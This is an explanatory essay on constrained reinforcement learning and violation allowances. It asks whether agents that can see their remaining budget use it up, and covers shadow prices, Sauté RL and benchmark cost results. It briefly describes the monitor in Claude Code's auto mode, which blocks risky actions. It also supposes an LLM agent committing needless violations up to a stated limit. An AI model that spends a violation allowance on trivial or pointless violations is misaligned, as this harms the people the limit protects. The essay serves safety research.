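# Do agents that know their remaining violation allowance learn to spend it?

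## What a violation allowance is and what it means to spend it

A violation allowance is the amount of rule-breaking, risk or error that an agent may run up over some period before a consequence follows. The agent can be a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. Drivers in Great Britain have such an allowance. A court can add penalty points to a driver's record for a motoring offence, and 12 or more points within three years can lead to disqualification, according to the government's guide *Penalty points (endorsements)*. A driver with nine points has broken the law at least once but may still drive.

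Engineers give simulated robots a similar allowance. They train the robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward, and they mark some patches of floor as hazards. In the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use tasks from this benchmark that last up to 1,000 steps and set the limit at 25 units of cost, which is 25 steps in a hazard at one unit per step.

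LLM agents, which are large language models that act over many steps through tools, can also have allowances. One example is Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs programs. In its "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty across a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This allowance counts attempts, since a blocked action never runs.

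Does an agent that knows its remaining violation allowance use it up instead of keeping its violations as low as possible? The answer depends on what "know" and "use up" mean, and each can mean several things.

### Keeping the account

The violation cost is the amount that a violation takes off the allowance. It is separate from the reward the agent earns for its task. *Penalty points (endorsements)* sets out a scale on which British driving offences carry between 1 and 11 points, with more for the serious ones. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a robot benchmark in which, for some tasks, the violation cost grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard.

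The remaining allowance, or balance, is the allowance minus the costs so far. A robot with an allowance of 25 that has incurred 10 units of cost has a balance of 15. Utilization is the share of the allowance used by the end of an episode (one run of the task), and slack is the amount left unused. If the robot's episode ends at this point, its utilization is 40% and its slack is 15.

The size of an allowance depends on exactly where the consequence starts. A driver risks disqualification at 12 points, so the allowance is really 11, and someone on nine points has two left, too few for a three-point offence. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which proposes a safety check for LLM agents, draws the line differently: a step whose estimated risk exactly equals the remaining allowance may go ahead, and the workflow stops afterwards. A driver may also have to pay a fine for each offence, long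 before the points run out, whereas the robot faces no penalty until it passes 25.

The choice of violation cost can change how much an allowance permits even if the limit stays the same. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, imagine a fleet of fifty purchasing agents whose employer tolerates $250,000 of exposure to loss per trading day. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses, so simply counting actions would either miss the dangerous ones or block far too many. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead charge each purchase against the allowance at a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds and recovery, which in their simulation comes to 52% of the purchase's value. The fleet can then place nine $50,000 orders in a day, compared with five if each order were charged at face value.

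### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write this situation down as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then collects a reward and possibly a violation cost, and the state changes. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. In essentially the form that Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, give, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

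$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the violation cost at that step, H is the number of steps, and d is the allowance. 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. Reward and cost are summed separately, so a violation does not itself lower the quantity to be maximized, provided the constraint still holds.

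The 𝔼 on the cost side makes d a limit on expected cost, so it has to hold only on average. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. A policy that incurs a cost of 24 in every episode causes more than twice as much violation in total, but none of its episodes exceeds the limit.

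A per-episode limit requires the costs of every run, not just the average across runs, to stay at or below d. Of the two policies, only the steady one meets this limit. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue for this stricter kind of limit using the example of aircraft, where landing safely 99% of the time may not be good enough. Tomilin and colleagues note, however, that expected-cost limits remain the most common choice in the field. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an expected-cost limit and states that this limit guarantees nothing about any particular run.

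Under a per-episode limit of 25, an agent can work out exactly how much more cost it may incur by subtracting its cost so far from 25. The same subtraction doesn't give a remaining allowance under an expected-cost limit, because that limit applies to the average across runs. A robot that has reached 30 in one run would have a balance of minus five, but it would still be within the limit if its other runs cost little enough to keep the average at 25 or below. An agent can have a real remaining allowance under an expected-cost limit only if someone pools the runs, for instance by allowing a total of 2,500 units over a fixed set of 100 episodes.

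### What the agent knows

An agent can be in one of four states of knowledge about its allowance.

A robot trained under a CMDP usually has no information about its violation allowance. Its policy takes in the current state, such as its position and the nearby hazards, but not the limit or the running total. Sootla and colleagues point out that this is odd, since one would expect the actions to depend on the constraint somehow. The limit still shapes the policy during training, so a robot trained with a limit of 25 may behave quite differently from one trained with a limit of 5.

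It may know only the limit. A driver who remembers the 12-point rule but has lost track of old convictions is in this position.

An agent may know only its running count. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, when the reviewing model in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason. The agent could therefore count the blocks in its own transcript, but it can't tell how close it is to the thresholds of three and twenty unless it has learned them elsewhere.

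An agent may know its balance because someone states it, or because it knows the limit and its count of violations and can subtract. British drivers can look up their points, and the threshold is public. For a robot, the designer has to add the balance to what the robot observes, a technique called state augmentation. Sun and colleagues treat the balance as necessary for what they call budget tasks, where violations are undesirable but tolerable up to a point. They also add the number of steps left, without which the balance means little. If an agent has a balance of 15, five steps to go and a maximum of one unit per step, the limit can no longer bind, and the agent is in effect free to do as it likes.

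These states are easy to confuse in an experiment. A language model whose context still holds its earlier actions may be able to work out its violation count without being told, so hiding the balance from it may require hiding the limit.

### Three things "spending" can mean

If a robot uses 24 of its 25 allowed units of violation in an episode, its utilization is 96%. Three different habits could produce that figure.

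The robot may have violated the constraint when doing so increased its reward. It might have crossed a hazard because that route to its goal took 10 steps and the safe route took 60, and done the same whenever the saving was large. Few people would object, at least if the limit was set with such cases in mind, because a violation allowance is meant to permit them.

Alternatively, the agent may have violated for a trivial gain because it had allowance left. With 20 units left and few steps to go, it clipped the corner of a hazard to save one step, which it would not have done with only one unit left. The CMDP formula treats this the same as the large saving, because any gain in reward counts in favour of a violation that fits under the limit. The two cases differ in the shadow price, which is how much more reward the agent could earn if the allowance were one unit larger. For the clipped corner,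 it is close to zero. The person who set the limit may care very much about the difference, particularly if somebody is standing in the hazard zone.

Finally, the robot may have treated the limit as a target and driven into hazards, even with nothing to collect there, until its violation count approached 25. An agent that only maximizes reward has no reason to do this, but a language model might if it interprets "up to 25 violations allowed" as a description of what the user expects to see.

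Utilization alone can't distinguish these habits, so an experimenter has to vary the conditions. If violations disappear when the shortcuts stop saving time, the agent was committing them to save time. If an agent commits violations for trivial gains because it has allowance to spare, those violations should become rarer as the balance shrinks, with the size of the gain held constant. An agent that aims at the limit will keep committing violations when there is nothing to gain, and its count will rise or fall with the limit it is given. Only the last two habits are troubling on their face, and an agent could use 96% of its budget without having either.

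### Violation allowances and resource budgets

LLM agents also work under resource budgets, which limit their tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), tool calls, steps or money. Using these budgets is not in itself harmful. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts budgets into internal ones, which an agent's computation uses up, and external ones, which its actions use up.

The arithmetic is the same for a resource budget as for a violation allowance. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) subtract what each turn uses from a balance, tell the agent the total and the remainder in plain language, and divide total spending by the budget to get what amounts to utilization. The equations would be the same if the budget counted unauthorized file deletions instead of tool calls. The CMDP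 also covers both kinds of limit. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list energy budgets, safety thresholds and limits on service failures as applications of the same model.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether leaving units unused is good. An unused tool call saves a little money, but an agent that gives up on a hard task with most of its calls left has served its user badly. An unused violation, however, is a harm that didn't happen. US radiation rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, define a principle called ALARA, "as low as is reasonably achievable", under which exposure should stay as far below the dose limits as is practical. A plant that exposes its workers to 95% of the limit when it could easily have managed 20% is within the limit but hasn't followed ALARA.

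The value of slack depends on a disputable view about harm. In mid-2026 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations. ALARA draws on the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose, however small, carries some risk, and the NRC had concluded that this model may lead to overly conservative protection at low doses. If low doses did no harm, reducing them further would achieve nothing. Under the proposal, plants would still manage doses below the limits, using a "graded approach".

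Error budgets in reliability engineering are a harder case. An online service that promises to handle 99.9% of requests has an error budget of 0.1%, and a team that exhausts it may have to stop releasing new features. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, argues that past a certain point more reliability makes a service worse, because it slows new features and raises costs while users hardly notice the improvement. Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer, therefore describes the error budget as headroom to "manage and spend". Failed requests harm the people who made them, so the error budget is a violation allowance, yet its owner does not want it left untouched. The owner wants faster releases and accepts some failures to get them, but would not want a team to break the service in the last week of the quarter just because some budget remained.

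Calling a limit a "budget" does little to settle whether unused allowance is worth anything. Whoever sets the limit has to decide that and build the preference into the agent's instructions or reward, because the limit doesn't contain it. The scoring rule in CRAX shows what happens when the preference is left out. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25, and credit a win to the safe method that earns the most reward, so a method that averages 24 beats one that averages zero if it earns slightly more reward.

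### Splitting the question

Whether agents learn to spend a known allowance is really three questions, each with its own experiment.

One question is how having a limit at all affects an agent's behavior. To answer it, we can compare an agent that can violate freely up to a limit of 25 with one that is penalized for every violation from the start, or with one under an outright ban. Sun and colleagues call tasks with such a ban binary tasks. None of these agents needs to see a remaining allowance. If the agent with the limit commits more violations, the form of the rule is enough to explain the difference, and knowledge of the remaining allowance plays no part.

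Another question is whether seeing the balance changes how much of the allowance an agent uses. To test this, the experimenter keeps the limit, task and reward fixed, and shows the balance to one group of agents but not the other. Higher utilization in the group that sees the balance isn't necessarily a problem. An agent that can't see how much remains may stay well below the limit as a precaution, and showing it the balance may let it take shortcuts that were already worth taking. The increase would be troubling if the extra violations brought little or no extra reward.

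An agent's use of its allowance may also depend on what training rewards. In Lamb and colleagues' work on resource budgets, one comparison agent reads the total and remaining budget in its prompt throughout training, but its reward ignores both. Other agents see the same information and lose reward for overspending, and under one scheme the loss begins with the first unit of cost. Applied to violations, a penalty that starts only at the limit would leave every violation below it unpenalized, while a penalty from the first violation would give the agent a reason to keep its count down even when it sees a large remaining balance. If agents trained under these two penalties develop different habits, they learned the difference from the reward. If a model that has never trained with a balance starts to violate more as soon as a line of text reports one, that habit has another source.

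## Why a limit alone leads an optimizer to use it

Suppose a company runs a courier robot in a town with a restricted zone it would prefer the robot to avoid. The robot makes ten deliveries a day. Cutting through the zone saves 9 minutes on one delivery, 7 on another, 4, 2 and 1 on three others, and nothing on the remaining five. The robot knows these figures in advance, and its reward is the number of minutes it saves.

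If the company allows three crossings a day, the robot makes the ones that save 9, 7 and 4 minutes, for a total of 20. Stopping at two would lose it 4 minutes and gain it nothing, because crossings within the allowance don't lower its reward. The only drawback of each crossing is that it leaves one fewer in the allowance.

With an allowance of eight, the robot crosses five times and saves 23 minutes. It leaves the other three crossings unused only because they would save no time. Its reward gives it no reason to avoid them, so the count of five assumes that the robot stays out of the zone when crossing makes no difference. If it broke ties at random, it would also make some crossings that save no time.

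The robot can do all this without knowing its balance. If it had learned in training to cross whenever that saves at least 4 minutes, it would make exactly three crossings a day and use its whole allowance.

### The limit as a price

The same reasoning applies to agents that solve a CMDP, and the standard way to show it is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian puts the reward, the violation cost and the limit d into one quantity:

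$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right]-d\right),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of violation cost. Since λd is the same for every policy, the best policy for a fixed λ is the one that earns the most total reward when the reward at each step is r_t − λc_t. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a common training method in which an ordinary learning algorithm maximizes this adjusted reward while a second procedure updates λ.

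For any λ, the maximum of L is at least as high as the best reward within the limit, because a policy that stays within the limit keeps all its reward and L adds a bonus of λ for each unit it leaves unused. A badly chosen λ therefore puts the maximum of L above that best reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the right λ makes the two equal, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare.

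Let R* be the reward of the best policy within the limit, C* its average cost, and λ* the multiplier that closes the gap. No policy can then push L above R*. But the best policy itself has an L of R* + λ*(d − C*), so λ*(d − C*) can't be positive. It can't be negative either, because λ* is at least zero and C* is at most d. Therefore:

$$\lambda^*\,(d-C^*)=0$$

This result is called complementary slackness. Either the average cost equals the limit, or the multiplier is zero, or both. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses the same relation for policies that choose partly at random.

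The multiplier is also the shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best achievable value would improve if the constraint were looser. If the courier is limited to three crossings, a fourth would save it 2 minutes, but if the limit is eight, a ninth would save no time. Because crossings come in whole units, any charge between 2 and 4 minutes would lead to the same three crossings, so λ* could be any number in that range. If the limit were an average of 2.5 crossings a day, the courier would make the crossings that save 9 and 7 minutes every day and the one that saves 4 minutes every other day, and the shadow price would be exactly 4.

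An optimizer uses its full allowance whenever the shadow price is above zero, however small. A robot allowed three crossings would make all three even if a fourth would save only one second. Complementary slackness therefore applies to trivial violations that a company would probably regret as well as to the valuable ones it had in mind.

The result also applies outside robotics. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) studies how to choose whom to treat when money is limited. The best rule is to treat a person if the benefit exceeds the cost multiplied by the shadow price. When the budget is the only binding constraint, expected spending equals the budget. Resource budgets for AI agents work the same way. In *CLAUSE* (2025), agents search a network of facts to answer questions, and tokens, delay and search size each have their own shadow price.

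Training pushes the agent towards the limit. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and to fall when it doesn't. Suppose the courier starts with a limit of three crossings and a λ of 8 minutes. It crosses once, for the 9-minute gain, which leaves it under the limit, so λ falls. A second crossing becomes worthwhile when λ drops below 7, and a third when it drops below 4. The courier then makes exactly three crossings, and λ stops changing. The penalty per violation thus keeps falling for an agent that stays under its limit, until the agent commits more violations or the penalty reaches zero.

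### When an optimizer leaves slack

The courier with eight crossings has slack because further violations would gain it nothing. Uncertainty can also produce slack, depending on the kind of limit.

Suppose each crossing uses 1 unit nine times out of ten and 2 units otherwise, perhaps because the robot sometimes strays back into the zone as it leaves. If the limit of 3 units applies to the daily average, the robot can still use all of it by crossing twice every day and a third time on about 73% of days. If the limit applies to each day separately, a robot that doesn't keep count can plan only one crossing, since two could use 4 units. It then uses an average of 1.1 units a day.

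A real agent also fails to find the best policy and makes errors in estimating its average cost, so it may stop short of the limit or exceed it. These errors are most dangerous for an agent that aims exactly at the limit, because even a small error in the wrong direction takes it over.

### Caps, charges and strict priorities

The company could replace the cap with a penalty of 5 minutes of reward per crossing. The robot would then make only the crossings that save 9 and 7 minutes. Or the company could tell the robot to choose the fastest route among those with the fewest crossings. This rule is lexicographic, meaning that it ranks routes the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

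| Rule | Crossings | Minutes saved, before any charge |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 crossings | 3 | 20 |
| At most 8 crossings | 5 | 23 |
| Charge of 5 minutes per crossing | 2 | 16 |
| Fewest crossings first | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 3 minutes per crossing would lead to the same three crossings as the limit of three. More generally, Paternain and colleagues show that limits and penalties produce the same set of best trade-offs between objectives. Someone who knows the task perfectly can therefore get the same behavior from either.

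The cap and the charge lead to different behavior when the task changes. Suppose the town opens a bypass, and each saving shrinks to a tenth of what it was. Under the cap, the robot still crosses three times a day to save a total of 2 minutes, because the cap doesn't make it weigh the harm against the gain. The 3-minute charge does, so under the charge it never crosses. If roadworks instead made each of the ten crossings save 9 minutes, the robot would cross ten times under the charge, which doesn't limit the total harm, but only three times under the cap, which does.

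A cap on the average over many days lies in between. If the bypass were open on half the days and there were roadworks on the other half, a robot limited to an average of three crossings a day would make none on the open days and six on the roadworks days. It would still use the whole allowance, but on the days when a crossing saves the most time.

One reason not to always use a charge is that someone has to choose its size. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints*, point out how hard it is to weigh the value of a scientific discovery against the loss of the underwater vehicle that might make it. An operator may find it much easier to name an acceptable chance of losing the vehicle. A company can also combine a charge with a cap. With a cap of three and a charge of 5 minutes, the courier would cross twice and could never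 cross more than three times, whatever happened to the roads.

The lexicographic rule is stricter than any fixed charge but less strict than a ban. If one customer lived inside the zone and the robot had to make every delivery, a ban would make the day's work impossible, whereas the lexicographic rule would permit the one unavoidable crossing. Its weakness is that it accepts any delay to avoid a single crossing. When outcomes are uncertain, it accepts any delay even to make a crossing very slightly less likely, so a robot that could refuse deliveries might never leave the depot.

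*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) uses the opposite order in one stage of training, holding the reward at the level the agent has already reached and then minimizing the violation cost. For the courier with an allowance of eight, this would rule out the crossings that save nothing but keep the one that saves a single minute.

### Spending a permitted risk of failure

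A limit can also apply to the probability of a failure. Engineers who plan routes for aircraft and underwater vehicles need such limits because optimized plans leave little room for error. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) explains that the best plan typically goes right up to its constraints. The shortest flight past a no-fly zone runs close to its edge, where a small gust can carry the aircraft inside. A limit on the probability of failure moves the route away from the edge, but the optimizer then chooses a route with about as much risk as the new limit allows.

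Ono and Williams illustrate this with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall over the whole race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere. They call this risk allocation. Their algorithm starts by dividing the permitted risk evenly among the steps of the journey and planning the best path. It then takes back part of the unused risk from steps where the path stays clear of the safety margin, gives it to steps where the path touches the margin, and plans again.

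Ono and Williams tested the algorithm in a simulation of an underwater vehicle above the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the bottom as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. The algorithm's plan had a 3.7% chance of failure. An older, more cautious method had a chance of failure below 0.001%, but its path averaged 80% higher above the sea floor. A third method went slightly lower than the algorithm but exceeded the limit, failing 8.5% of the time.

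*Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), a follow-up paper by the same two researchers, proves that permitting more risk never makes the best plan worse, because every plan that met the old limit also meets the new one. Over 237 random problems with a 5% limit, their plans failed 3.78% of the time on average. They treat the gap below 5% as a measure of "conservatism", a shortcoming of the method. The gap probably arises largely because the algorithm adds up the risk at each step, which counts a failure twice if one disturbance pushes the vehicle out of bounds at two steps. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) applies a similar algorithm with a 3% limit. The true risk came very close to 3%, while dividing the risk evenly left it far below.

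### What the limit doesn't count

A financial model shows how an optimizer can stay within its limit and still do more damage than it would without one. Under a value-at-risk limit, an investment manager must keep the probability of ending with less than a given amount of wealth at or below a set level, such as 1%. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives how a manager who maximizes expected utility would act under this limit.

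In moderately bad markets, the manager pays for full protection and ends exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which together have a probability of exactly 1%, the manager buys no protection, because it is most expensive there and the limit depends only on whether wealth falls below the floor, not on how far. The money spent on protection elsewhere also leaves the manager with less in these markets. In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, the manager's losses in the worst markets were 1% to 10% larger than those of an investor with no risk limit. When the market is falling but the outcome is still open, the manager may even hold more stock than that investor would, hoping to finish at the floor.

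Basak and Shapiro also consider a limit on the expected size of the losses. A manager under this limit buys some protection against the worst markets too, and loses less in them than an investor with no limit. In many realistic cases, the value-at-risk manager lost two to ten times as much in those markets. Both managers may use their whole allowance, so utilization alone wouldn't distinguish them. The incentive depends on whether greater harm uses more of the allowance. A robot that uses one unit for entering a hazard, however deep it goes, has the same incentive to ignore the depth as the value-at-risk manager has to ignore the size of the worst losses.

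These results come from theory, not from the records of real managers, and they depend on how prices move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the problem is milder when prices can jump suddenly, because the manager then buys more protection. In a related model of the whole market, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg find that value-at-risk managers tend to make prices less volatile, as regulators intend, but sometimes make extreme losses more likely.

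### How close trained agents come to their limits

Researchers have trained neural networks under such limits for about a decade. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method it described as maximizing reward while "approximately satisfying constraints". *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main framework for safe exploration research and introduced Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium.

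Ma and colleagues compared their own method, ACPO, with CPO and three others in Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lag adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, IPO uses a penalty that grows as the cost nears the limit, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and cutting violations. Unlike Sauté RL, none of the five methods adds the remaining allowance to what the robot observes. They trained two simulated robots, Point and Car, on two tasks, Goal and Circle, with five training runs for each combination. The cost limit was 25, and the average costs were as follows.

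| Method | Car, Goal | Point, Goal | Car, Circle | Point, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 26.9 | 26.7 | 24.3 | 1.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 21.0 | 33.5 | 151.6 | 92.0 |
| IPO | 27.5 | 27.9 | 26.8 | 6.2 |
| CPO | 27.7 | 26.4 | 35.1 | 12.9 |
| CRPO | 30.4 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 109.1 |

In the Goal tasks, all ten averages lie between 21 and 34, and nine are above the limit of 25. Five different algorithms would be unlikely to end up so close to 25 on both robots unless the limit had caused it. Agents can therefore use about 100% of their allowance without seeing their balance. If an agent that does see its balance also uses nearly all of its allowance, that alone is not evidence that seeing the balance made a difference.

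The results on the Circle tasks are much less clear. PPO-Lag's average cost of 151.6 is about six times the limit of 25, and its runs varied widely, so this looks like a failure of training rather than a deliberate use of the allowance. The Point robot's results suggest that further violation can stop adding reward. CPO earned a reward of 32.69 at a cost of 12.9, while CRPO earned 32.75 at a cost of 109.1. Since more than eight times as much violation brought almost no extra reward, the shadow price at the limit is probably near zero, and complementary slackness then allows the agent to leave some of its allowance unused. The large variation between runs makes this reading uncertain.

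A clearer case comes from the same researchers' work with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. The robot had eight kinds of violation cost, each with a limit of 2. Five had little to do with the reward and stayed near zero throughout training. The other three, which included abrupt changes in the motor commands, were closely tied to the reward, and under ACPO the robot used between 43% and 85% of those allowances. It stayed below the limits even where violations helped, perhaps partly because ACPO's penalty, like IPO's, starts to grow before the cost reaches the limit.

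Researchers also select for high utilization. Ma and colleagues rate a Safety-Gymnasium result more highly the closer its cost is to the limit, whether above or below. By this standard, ACPO's cost of 26.9 on the Car robot's Goal task is better than PPO-Lag's 21.0, although only PPO-Lag stayed within the limit. If training settles on a cost far below the allowance, ACPO loosens its working limit, because its designers regard such a policy as too conservative. CRAX's scoring rule also encourages high utilization, but less strongly.

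## What changes when the agent can see its remaining allowance

Agents can use their whole allowance without seeing their balance, but seeing it can change what they do, especially when the limit applies to every run. Take the courier whose crossings use 1 unit nine times out of ten and 2 units otherwise. Under a limit of 3 units a day, it can plan only one crossing if it keeps no count. If it can see its balance, it first makes the crossing that saves 9 minutes (assuming that delivery comes first). Nine times out of ten it then has 2 units left, enough for another crossing even if that one uses 2 units, so it crosses again to save 7 minutes. Otherwise it has 1 unit left and stays out of the zone for the rest of the day.

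When the courier can see its balance, its average use rises from 1.1 units to 2.09, or from 37% of the allowance to 70%, and the time it saves rises from 9 minutes to 15.3. Its reward is the same in both cases. It no longer has to keep a margin against bad luck every day, and gives up the second crossing only on days when it has already had bad luck.

### Adding the balance to what the agent observes

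In Sauté RL, their 2022 method, Sootla and colleagues make two changes to the agent's task. The first is state augmentation, with a balance z that starts at the allowance d:

$$z_1 = d,\qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$$

The general version also divides by a discount factor at each step, but they set this factor to 1 in their experiments. They also divide the balance by d, so the agent sees the fraction of its allowance left, starting from 1.

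They then change the reward once the balance is negative:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0\end{cases}$$

Violation costs are never negative, so a balance that has fallen below zero stays there, and the agent receives a reward of −n on every remaining step. If n were infinite, no policy with any chance of overspending could be the best. A computer needs a finite n, and Sootla and colleagues proved that as n grows, the value of the best policy approaches its value in the infinite case.

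These changes remove the constraint from the problem, so no multiplier λ is needed. An ordinary learning algorithm can train the agent, because all the changes are in the task. Sootla and colleagues tried this with five algorithms. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright under a limit of 30, the versions built on three standard algorithms stayed within the limit in every test run. CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some runs.

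As before, a violation within the allowance has no penalty except that it lowers the balance. If V(s, z) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s with balance z, then using one unit of the allowance reduces its expected future reward by V(s, z) − V(s, z − 1). This difference is the unit's shadow price, which changes during the episode. It is high when the agent will need the unit for a valuable shortcut later, and zero when the agent has more balance than it can use. An agent that sees its balance therefore has a reason to save its allowance for a better use, but not to leave any of it unused at the end of the episode.

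### Why the best action depends on the balance

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-step example of the dependence. In a slightly adapted version, the cost limit is 0.5 per episode. The agent has no choice at the first step, which has a cost of 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. At the second step, it can take a safe action with no cost and a reward of 0.5, or a risky action with a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 1.

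An agent that sees its remaining allowance takes the risky action if the first step used none of it, and the safe action otherwise. It earns an average reward of 0.75 and uses the full allowance of 0.5 in every episode. An agent that can't tell how much the first step used has to take the safe action every time, since the risky one would exceed the allowance in half of all episodes. It earns 0.5 and uses 0.25 on average. Seeing the remaining allowance therefore raises average reward by half and utilization from 50% to 100%.

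*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a picture of two routes. A robot has to pass through a hazard to reach its goal, and it can stay within its allowance on either route. The routes cross in the middle. Suppose the allowance is 10, and that the green route uses 8 of it before the crossing and 2 after, while the blue route uses 2 before and 8 after. A robot that arrives on the green route and leaves on the blue one uses 16, which is over the allowance. The robot can't choose its way out from its position alone, because that is the same on both routes, but it can if it also sees its remaining allowance, which is 2 if it arrived on green and 8 if it arrived on blue.

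The best action can also change abruptly with the balance. Chen and colleagues imagine an agent with a balance of b that can choose between three actions. One uses slightly less than b and earns nothing, another uses exactly b and earns 0.5, and the third uses slightly more than b and earns 1. The agent should take the action that earns 0.5, but if its balance were slightly higher, it should take the one that earns 1. A small rounding error in the balance could therefore halve the agent's reward or push it over the limit.

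Showing the agent its balance also makes the task larger, because the agent has to learn what to do at every combination of state and balance. The added difficulty is less than the number of combinations implies, because the rule for updating the balance is subtraction and the agent doesn't have to discover it. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the reward lost during learning that grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible balances.

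### Hiding the balance but keeping the penalty

Sootla and colleagues tested the two parts of Sauté RL separately on a double pendulum, which the agent has to keep upright, with an allowance of 40. They designed this task so that reward and safety conflict. Under their cost formula, each step with the first arm exactly upright uses 0.5 of the allowance, so the allowance covers 80 such steps in an episode that can last 200.

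With both parts in place, the agent used nearly all of its allowance. Sootla and colleagues tried six values of the penalty n, from 0 to 100,000, and the average cost was always between 37.6 and 38.4, or 94% to 96% of the limit of 40. At least 95% of episodes stayed below the limit at every value, including n = 0, where overspending seems only to have stopped the agent from earning more reward.

Without the penalty, an agent that could still see its remaining allowance behaved much like one with no limit. Seeing the allowance had little effect by itself, because the agent's reward didn't depend on it.

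When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the balance from the agent, costs fell far below the limit and the agent did much worse at the task. They suggest that the agent "hedges its bets by not using the whole safety budget". They show this result only in a plot, without giving the numbers.

The limit, the task and the reward stayed the same, so seeing the remaining allowance caused the agent to use more of it. The extra violations also brought extra reward, as they did for the courier. This task could hardly have produced violations for trivial gains, because keeping the pendulum upright both earns the reward and uses up the allowance.

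Hiding the balance made little difference on the simpler task of swinging up a single pendulum. Every test episode began from nearly the same position, so the agent had about the same balance at the same point in every run. It could act as if it knew its balance without observing it. A researcher who experimented on a task like this could easily conclude that the balance doesn't matter.

### Why an agent that sees its balance can use less

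In other tests, the agent that saw its balance used less of its allowance than agents that didn't. Sootla and colleagues compared Sauté RL with several alternatives on Reacher, where a robot arm must move near an unsafe region, and on Point Goal, where a robot starts from a random position and has a hazard close to its goal. The limit was 10 on Reacher and 20 on Point Goal. The figures below are violation costs recorded during training. A 99th percentile of 9.12 means 99% of episodes had a violation cost of 9.12 or less.

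| Method | Sees its balance | Reacher, average | Reacher, 99th percentile | Point Goal, average | Point Goal, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 55.08 |
| Sauté RL | Yes | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| CPO | No | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| Lagrangian | No | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| Limit on the worst 1% | No | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 33.02 |

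On Reacher, CPO used almost exactly the full allowance on average, but it exceeded the limit in more than one episode in ten. Sauté RL used 45% of the allowance on average, and its highest-use episodes stayed just under the limit. The two agents' task scores differed by less than 1%.

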